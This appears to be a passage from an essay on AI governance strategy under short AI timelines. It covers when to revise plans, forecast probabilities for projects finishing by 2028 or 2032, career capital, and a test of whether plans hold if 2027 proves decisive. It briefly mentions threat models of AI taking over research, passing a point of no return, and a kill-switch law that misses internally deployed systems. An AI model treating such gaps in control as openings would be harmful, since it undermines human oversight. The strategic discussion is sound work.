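People who avoid these mistakes can still make the opposite one and change their plans too little. Lintz thought many people in AI governance had built their plans around another Democratic administration, or assumed there would be one. After the 2024 election they needed new plans, and Lintz doubted that small adjustments would be enough. If a plan has hardly changed since the officials or laws it depends on went away, its owners are probably keeping it out of habit.

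Lawmakers can also keep a design out of habit when it no longer fits the problem. Lintz warned in January 2025 that rules covering only released models would miss the most dangerous systems, which companies might use internally for a long time before releasing them. This was one of Lintz's best predictions, but the AI Kill Switch Act of 2026 still applies only to systems that a company offers to others.

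Repeated delays are another sign. Suppose a project began in January 2023 and its leaders expected results in five years. On Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026, a project finishing in January 2028 has about an 81% chance of being in time. If the project has slipped by a year every year, then in January 2027 its leaders will still be promising results in five years. That moves the finish to January 2032 and lowers the chance to about 46%. Continuing at that point amounts to starting a new five-year project, though the leaders may feel they are keeping to a sensible old plan.

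A project that has kept to its schedule is different, because only the remaining time matters in deciding whether to continue. A student four years into a six-year doctorate needs only two more years. But a professor who recruits another student each autumn out of habit makes a new commitment of five or six years each time.

A plan that no forecast could change has probably not been thought through, though some people defend slow plans as good on any timeline. Elmore argues that a strong project shouldn't depend on every new forecast, and this seems right for small changes. But Levin replied with several questions that depend on dates, including whether to go to graduate school, when donors should spend, and whether the current administration will make the crucial choices. Another commenter pointed out that even a campaign for a pause has to decide how fast to spend its money.

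Todd, who also replied, thought people shouldn't adjust their plans from month to month. But he thought forecasts had changed enough between 2022 and 2024 for many people to reconsider, and that general movement building for effective altruism had become less attractive compared with direct work on AI. He still wanted many people to build up skills and influence into the 2030s, because this can multiply their leverage by about ten. With a multiplier that large, a career plan could be worthwhile even if it had only a 20% chance of paying off in time. People with such a plan should be able to say where the multiplier comes from, since "career capital" is also an easy excuse for staying put.

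The last sign is that people reconsider only when something dramatic happens. Zvi criticised people for changing their forecasts only after METR's report. They then had to decide in a rush, which makes the opposite mistakes more likely. An organisation is less likely to swing from one error to the other if it reviews its slow projects every six months and writes down beforehand what would make it stop one.

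### Plans that work whether or not 2027 is decisive

Zvi's test covers both kinds of mistake. A plan fails if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it wouldn't work should the crucial events come later. He thinks it unlikely but realistic that humanity could pass the point of no return in 2027, so planners have to take both that date and later ones seriously.

Leong's imagined group fails the first half of the test if it recruits only beginners. It could pass by also running a short course for experienced engineers, some of whom might change jobs within the year. A campaign that uses up all its money and goodwill on getting a company to pause by September 2027 fails the second half. It does better if it also produces a tested way to measure automated research, which a later campaign or law could use. Jurkovic's advice from 2024 mostly passes, which may be why he could twice move his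 date by two years without changing the advice.

Taken strictly, the first half is too demanding, because Zvi has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody builds it in 2027. It is more practical to ask what a project will have achieved by the end of 2027, and what its staff will do in January 2028 if AI has not taken over research. A project that needs until 2032 does poorly on the first question, so its funder also needs quicker projects.
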